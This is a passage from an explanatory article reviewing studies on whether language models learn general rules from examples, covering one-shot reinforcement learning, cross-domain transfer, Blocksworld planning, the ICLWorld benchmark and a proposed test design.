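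Another kind of training text had almost the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises, each with a definition of a label or rule followed by a question about it. In one, the definition is "California is called Wisconsin" and the question is what California's new name is. Fine-tuning on these exercises improved SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy at sorting texts into categories with made-up names. The gain was 17.6 points for questions sorted by type, 17.2 for encyclopedia entries and 3.7 for Yahoo posts, although the exercises contained none of these datasets. The model's results on the word-ending task did not change, and it lost a few points on questions about relationships.

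Both tasks require a model to look up a definition in the prompt and use it, but training on one did not improve performance on the other. Similarly, the model that learned from questions about lakes failed on questions about islands.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Reinforcement learning can also use a single example. The model attempts the problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Some of the reported gains extend well beyond that problem.

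Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. Each training step included 1,024 attempts at it. They then tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

| Training problems | Algebra (%) | Geometry (%) | Number theory (%) | Precalculus (%) | All of MATH500 (%) |
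|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 |
| One algebra problem | 88.7 | 56.1 | 79.0 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| One geometry problem | 89.5 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| 1,209 mixed problems | 91.9 | 58.5 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 75.2 |

The algebra problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model already reached the correct answer, 12.7, in 58 percent of its attempts, and the answer key wrongly lists 12.8.

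Much of the gain didn't depend on the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the score rose from 36.0 to 63.4 percent in 20 steps, about 70 percent of the gain from the full method. They acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from correcting the format of the model's answers. The answer key still mattered, because the score was only 57.0 percent when the key was 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to match.

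Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, compared the two uses of an example directly. They put a single problem in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, or trained the model on the same problem, and tested it on many subjects:

| Use of the problem | Maths (%) | Physics (%) | Biology (%) | Average of eight subject groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 20.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
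| Prealgebra problem in the prompt | 22.3 | 11.2 | 40.3 | 19.4 |
| Training on the prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| DNA problem in the prompt | 18.6 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Training on the DNA problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

For both problems, training on the problem helped more than including it in the prompt. In the prompt, the prealgebra problem added 35 points in biology but only 2 in maths. This difference is easier to explain if the model had been giving its biology answers in an unusable form than if the example conveyed mathematical skill.

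The DNA problem, which other models wrote to combine several sciences, is to calculate how many photons it takes to break all the bonds in a fragment. The answer key gives two, but two photons supply only about 599 of the 600 kilojoules per mole required by the problem's figures, so the answer should be three. The DNA problem was the most effective training problem in the study, even though its answer, like the sail problem's, was apparently wrong.

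### Where a single problem stops helping

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated this kind of training with other models and tasks. Training on one maths problem raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.8 to 65.2 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 32.5 to 30.3. Training on a full dataset raised Llama's score to 38.6 percent. Wu and colleagues argue that training on a single problem brings out abilities a model already has, and Llama had less ability in maths to begin with.

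On SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of logic puzzle, training on one puzzle helped neither model, while a full dataset took Qwen from 1.5 to 42.6 percent. That comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen's initial attempts at the chosen puzzle had all failed. The training method scores each attempt against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores +3.9 and each of the others scores −0.26, so training favours the successful one. If all 16 fail, every *r* equals the mean, so the model has nothing to learn from.

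Wu and colleagues therefore trained the models on two puzzles that they could sometimes solve. Qwen had solved the first in 5 of 16 attempts and the second in 1 of 16. Both models soon solved the training puzzle reliably and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types of puzzle.

### Training on a whole domain

More training problems do not necessarily widen the transfer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Their logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and their puzzles came in 36 types. These are the gains in percentage points:

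| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| *Accuracy at the start (%)* | *36–42* | *8–11* | *20–22* | *2–3* |

Training on any domain helped with maths, while logic and puzzles mostly required training in the same domain. The researchers suggest that the model had seen a lot of maths before this training, but little logic and few puzzles.

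The starting scores suggest another explanation for the maths and science columns. GPQA, the science test, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The starting scores were only 8 to 11 percent, and the models trained on maths and logic were still below 25 percent at the end. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) measured the same untrained model at 71.6 percent on MATH500 and 43.4 percent on GPQA, higher than any final score in those two columns. The first study's prompts or scoring must have missed much of what the model could already do, and training on almost anything may have made that ability show up in the scores.

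*Where and What to Reward?* still found some transfer, even though its starting scores were higher. Reinforcement learning on maths raised accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, but made no difference on GPQA.

Training on a second domain can also lower a model's performance on the first. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on science scored 38.3 percent on GPQA, but only 25.4 percent after further training on maths. A model trained on maths first and science second scored 40.8 percent.

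## What narrow transfer shows about rule learning

Training on one logic puzzle helped Qwen2.5-7B with other puzzles of that type and with no others, and many examples in prompts have had equally narrow effects. It is tempting to conclude that the model never learned the rule behind the example. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The example raised accuracy on its own group of problems, A, but not on another group, B.
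2. One rule solves both groups.
3. The example shows which rule that is.
4. The model had room to improve on B.
5. The model knew what form of answer the test on B would accept.
6. A model that had learned the rule could carry it out on B.

If all six premises are true, the model did not learn the rule. The argument fails if any of them is false, and the accuracy scores establish only the first.

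### Checking the premises

Narrow transfer is evidence against rule learning only when the two groups of problems look different but share a rule, as towers of three blocks and towers of twenty do. Often no single rule covers both groups. A solved widget problem can teach a model to repeat the stated time, but that rule doesn't help with the price of a bat and ball, so a model that had learned it perfectly would still do no better on that problem.

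The example may also fit several rules, as the lake questions did, and a model that picks an unintended one has still learned a rule. Even careful designers produce ambiguous examples. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, with three solved pairs to show each rule. They checked the 1,600 puzzles by hand and had to correct 6.2 percent because the rules were inconsistent or the examples were ambiguous.

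Examples have less and less room to raise scores on some tests. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked seven models to write out all the moves for a sliding-tile puzzle, with no tools and no examples. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached the goal in all 1,200 attempts, including on puzzles that need at least 60 moves. An example couldn't raise those scores, but it might help the models find shorter solutions, because only 27 percent of Astra's plans for the puzzles of up to 40 moves were as short as possible.

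The premise about format does not hold when a model answers a sentiment question with word tags, as the Llama-2 models did. The premise about carrying out the rule is the hardest to check, and most of the disputed cases depend on it.

### Why broad gains don't prove rule learning

A broad gain is not reliable evidence that the model learned the intended rule, either. An example can help with many types of problem by showing the model what format to answer in. A model can also solve new problems with a different rule that happens to give the same answers on them as the intended one.

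Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such rules by asking models to state the rule along with each answer. They used ConceptARC, an older set of 480 grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and the prompt represents colours as numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 said the rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest of them. This rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer on the test row, but on a row such as 5, 1, 9 it would give 5 instead of 1.

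OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent of these puzzles from text, while people solved 73 percent from images. But the best models' rules matched the intended ones considerably less often than people's did. Some of these unintended rules would work on many new puzzles, so Beger and colleagues don't call them incorrect. But they show that a correct answer is weak evidence about which rule produced it.

Testing each rule several times makes a lucky match less likely. Mondorf and colleagues used ten test grids per puzzle. The best model by average accuracy, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids for less than 24 percent of the puzzles. If a model always solved either all or none of a puzzle's grids, its percentage of grids solved would equal its percentage of puzzles fully solved. If it had an independent 63.5 percent chance on every grid, it would solve all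 ten only about 1 percent of the time. The results lie between these extremes, which suggests that models apply some rules reliably but have learned many others incompletely or apply them unreliably.

### Building towers of blocks

The best evidence for the argument from narrow transfer comes from Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs in which a hand rearranges blocks one at a time to reach a goal arrangement. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) concentrates on an easy version in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower in a stated order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn.

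The test problems had 3 to 20 blocks, while the worked examples built towers of 2 or 3. Stechly and colleagues wrote several prompts, some with procedures for any planning problem and others with procedures for towers alone. These are the scores on 261 tower problems:

| Prompt | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
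| Solved Blocksworld problems without working | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Working that checks whether each move is allowed | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Working for any Blocksworld problem: unstack everything, then build | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Working for towers only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues also tested each prompt on the full range of problems that its procedure can solve. In these tests, worked examples made a meaningful difference only for the narrowest classes of problem. The narrowest class had goals in alphabetical order, so the model could keep adding the next letter. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the number of blocks grew. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a general procedure.

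The same procedure builds a tower of 3 and a tower of 20, and the worked example spelled out that procedure. The form of the answer also stayed the same whatever the tower's height. GPT-4's score could improve by up to 96 points.

The comparison between prompts is weaker evidence of narrow transfer than the drop in accuracy on larger problems. The general Blocksworld procedure gave GPT-4 86 percent of the gain that the tower procedure gave, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general one, although Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt came near the full improvement on towers. These models could evidently use a procedure broader than the problem required.

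The fall with size depends on the premise about carrying out the rule. A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, because the hand has to pick up and place every block except the bottom one. Suppose a model knows the procedure and gets each action right 98 percent of the time. It will then complete

0.98⁴ = 92 percent of towers with 3 blocks

0.98³⁸ = 46 percent of towers with 20 blocks

A decline therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the procedure. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with another task, simplifying nested sums such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)). Five models correctly answered all 118 single operations that such sums can contain, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long sums after seeing worked examples. The researchers inferred that it had not learned the procedure. But to simplify a long sum, a model must also find the innermost brackets and copy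 everything else without a mistake, and the test of single operations didn't measure either skill.

On a simpler task, the examples helped with much larger problems. The model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after each person on a list had either flipped it or left it alone. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on lists of up to four people, and its accuracy first dropped below 90 percent at 31. Stechly and colleagues regard the task as little more than counting, but the model still carried out the procedure on lists far longer than those it handled perfectly.

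### Later models on the same kind of problem

Reasoning models soon did better on small Blocksworld problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of problems with 3 to 5 blocks without an example. Accuracy still fell with size, to 23.6 percent on problems with 6 to 20 blocks. In the same study, adding one solved Blocksworld problem to the prompt lowered the accuracy of eight out of ten ordinary models, even though the example was of the right type. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 62.6 to 47.3 percent.

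Newer models can solve problems with far more blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld problems from a set that goes up to 477 blocks. The best conventional planning program solved 29, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Across eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini solved 245 of 360, and the best conventional program solved 234.

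The two examples in the prompt came from other kinds of planning problem, so they could not have shown Gemini how to stack blocks. But Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table and then built the goal from scratch, the procedure that Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach in 2024. Gemini had probably learned to do this in training. Even when the researchers replaced every name with a random string, its written reasoning identified the problem as Blocksworld from its structure.

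Recognition can't explain all of Gemini's success. Gemini never recognised the disguised versions of four of the other kinds of problem, yet across those four it solved only seven fewer problems than it did without the disguise.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) put a solved Blocksworld problem in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro then built towers of over 100 blocks, though it had to move other blocks out of the way to reach each one. It also solved many of the problems when they were presented as abstract graphs, but began to fail at about 90 blocks. According to the main text, its successful plans were always as short as possible. But a later passage gives a success rate of about 58 percent, with only 21 percent of problems solved in the fewest moves, so most of the successful plans must have been longer than necessary.

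The 2024 scores no longer show what models can do. But the two newer studies don't show that an example taught the procedure, because neither includes a prompt without examples. To find out whether a model learns from an example, researchers need to test it on a rule the model couldn't have known beforehand.

### ICLWorld: three rules for one goal

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, built a benchmark around such rules. Its 160 tasks ask a model to operate a computer or a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has one goal but three versions of the rule for reaching it, and the prompt gives the rule either as text or as a video of someone following it. These are two of the tasks:

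| Goal | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite three messages to customers | Small first letter, capitals for the rest | Capital first letter, small letters for the rest | Capitalise every word |
| Put four blocks in a box in order | Red, yellow, blue, green | Red, green, blue, yellow | Green, blue, yellow, red |

A model that always does what seems natural can satisfy at most one of the three. As a further check, Liu and colleagues gave three models the goal without any rule. The models succeeded on 3 to 8 percent of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks, and the few successes were lucky guesses. With a video of the rule, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 76 percent of the same computer tasks.

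The benchmark tests how far a rule carries at three levels. Replay repeats the situation in the video exactly. The next level keeps the program but changes the content, so that the model might have to edit different song titles. The last level moves the task to an unfamiliar program with another layout, or to a different robot arm and table. These are the average success rates on computer tasks, under rule C:

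| Models and form of the rule | Replay (13 tasks) | New content (same 13 tasks) | New content (37 tasks) | New program (same 37 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, video | 100% | 88.5% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, text | 80.8% | 84.6% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| Four weaker models, video | 84.6% | 46.2% | 19.6% | 31.8% |
| Four weaker models, text | 57.7% | 53.8% | 23.0% | 34.5% |

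The weaker models lost nearly half of their success with video when the content changed but the rule stayed the same, apparently because they had been repeating the actions in the video. The two strongest models kept most of their success on new content and all of it in new programs. Researchers who tested only the weaker models might have wrongly concluded that language models in general imitate demonstrations instead of extracting rules. This is a good reason not to generalise from GPT-4 in 2024.

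ICLWorld is limited evidence for rule learning. The replay comparison has only 13 tasks, so the strongest models' drop from 100 to 88.5 percent amounts to three failed runs. The new programs keep the same goal and rule, so the comparison tests transfer only within one problem type. Many of the rules also use operations that every model can already perform, such as capitalising words. For these rules, the model has to identify which operation the user wants, which is closer to task recognition than to learning a new operation.

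Astra also happened to do best under rule C, succeeding on 76 percent of 37 computer tasks, compared with 49 percent under each of the other two rules. It succeeded on 38 percent of the tasks under all three rules. Liu and colleagues point out that this is half its rate under rule C alone. The comparison is a little harsh, since the score for all three could not have been higher than 49 percent.

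### Finding a rule and carrying it out

Even the strongest models succeeded on only about a quarter of ICLWorld's robot tasks. To find out why, Liu and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the rule before its first move. In a subset of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 98 percent of the robot questions correctly but succeeded on 20 percent of the runs. On computer tasks, it answered 97 percent of the questions correctly and succeeded on 58 percent of the runs.

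In one run, Astra had to load coloured blocks into a box in the order shown in a video. It named the right order and picked up the right block, but the block didn't settle into place, and Astra gave up after several attempts to grip it again. Low accuracy here reflects clumsiness with a robot arm, so it is weak evidence of whether the model had found the rule. However, the 98 percent score on multiple-choice questions may overstate how well the model had worked out the rule, because choosing an answer is easier than stating the rule unprompted.

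A similar gap appears in tasks that need no physical skill. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 examples of made-up words translated into sequences of colours, where "dax" might mean "red". They asked it to write down the translation rules and had a separate program apply them to new phrases. The program translated every new phrase correctly in over 80 percent of the problem sets, but GPT-4 got almost no set completely right when it applied its own rules.

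In these cases GPT-4 had found the rule but couldn't apply it, so its answers don't show that it learned nothing from the examples. When it went straight from the examples to the answers, without a written rule, its answers made it seem to have learned more than it had. It translated 62 percent of the phrases correctly but didn't get a single set completely right.

Beger and colleagues found the same gap with images. When o3 received the grids as images, without tools, its accuracy fell from 77 to 6 percent, but a substantial share of the rules that models produced from images were the intended ones. One cause was that the models often got the grid size wrong.

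A model can also state a rule correctly without having learned to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94 percent of the time. Yet after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 percent of the tasks that involved producing an example of it and 40 percent of those that involved editing one. When sorting examples from non-examples, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time. The published failure rate for sorting is higher, at 0.55, because it is scaled so that 1 means guessing.

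Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a correct definition is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a language model. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. GPT-4o could explain an alternating rhyme scheme correctly and then write lines that didn't rhyme. The paper tested older models, but its point about method still applies. A test that separates people who understand from people who don't may not do so for a model.

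### People also improve most on one type

Narrow transfer is common in people too. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) gave 189 people five false matchstick equations in Roman numerals, each of which can be made true by moving one stick. For instance, IV = III + III becomes VI = III + III when the first stick moves to the other side of the V. Other types of equation require a different kind of move, such as turning an equals sign into a minus sign.

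One group got five problems of the same type, and the other got one of each type. According to the researchers' statistical model, accuracy in the first group rose from 32 percent on the first problem to 75 percent on the fifth. In the second group it stayed between 32 and 39 percent. After their first success, people in the first group solved 84 percent of the remaining problems, in 90 seconds on average. Those in the second group solved 44 percent, in 179 seconds on average.

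The people in the first group had learned a rule that works for a single type of problem, and after their first success they began to say more often what kind of problem they were facing. The second group's lack of improvement shows only that knowing one move isn't enough to work out the others.

The comparison with models is loose, because these people practised and found out whether each answer was right, whereas a model with a one-shot prompt reads a finished solution. Still, if narrow improvement doesn't prove that people are merely matching patterns, we need further evidence to conclude that models are.

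### A test that could support a claim of rule learning

A good test would start with an invented rule and at least two rival rules that give different answers to the same questions, as in ICLWorld. Without an example, the model's accuracy should be close to chance. The example, or small set of examples, must rule out the rival rules, and researchers should check this by applying each rival rule to the examples.

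Every prompt should describe the answer format. One control prompt should contain an unrelated solved problem in the same format, to catch gains that come from the form of the answer or from more careful work. On some test questions, copying the example should give a different answer from applying the rule.

Testing whether a model has learned a rule takes several questions, including some with larger problems and some in unfamiliar settings. Suppose a wrong rule agrees with the right one on 80 percent of questions. A model that follows the wrong rule has an 80 percent chance of passing a one-question test, but only an 11 percent chance of answering ten out of ten correctly.

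Finally, the researchers should state the rule outright in another prompt and see how well the model carries it out. This gives a fairer ceiling than 100 percent. The share of the possible benefit that the example delivers is then

(accuracy with the example − accuracy with neither) / (accuracy with the rule stated − accuracy with neither)

ICLWorld has the scores needed for three models on its set of 37 computer tasks, with the video as the example:

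| Model | No rule (%) | Rule stated (%) | Video (%) | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4 | 67.6 | 75.7 | 113% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7 | 24.3 | 8.1 | 25% |

One task is worth 2.7 points, so Astra's lead with video is only three tasks. The difference between the other two models is more informative. Both did badly, but the video helped GLM as much as the written rule did, so its main difficulty was probably doing the tasks. DeepSeek sometimes followed a written rule but rarely followed one shown in a video, which suggests it often failed to work out the rule from the video.

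The same comparison can repair the argument based on narrow transfer. Suppose a model applies a rule to group B problems when the prompt states the rule, but not when the prompt gives an example that rules out the alternatives. Then the model's failure can't be explained by an inability to apply the rule. If the answer format is also controlled, the most likely explanation is that the model did not infer a rule that covers B from the example.
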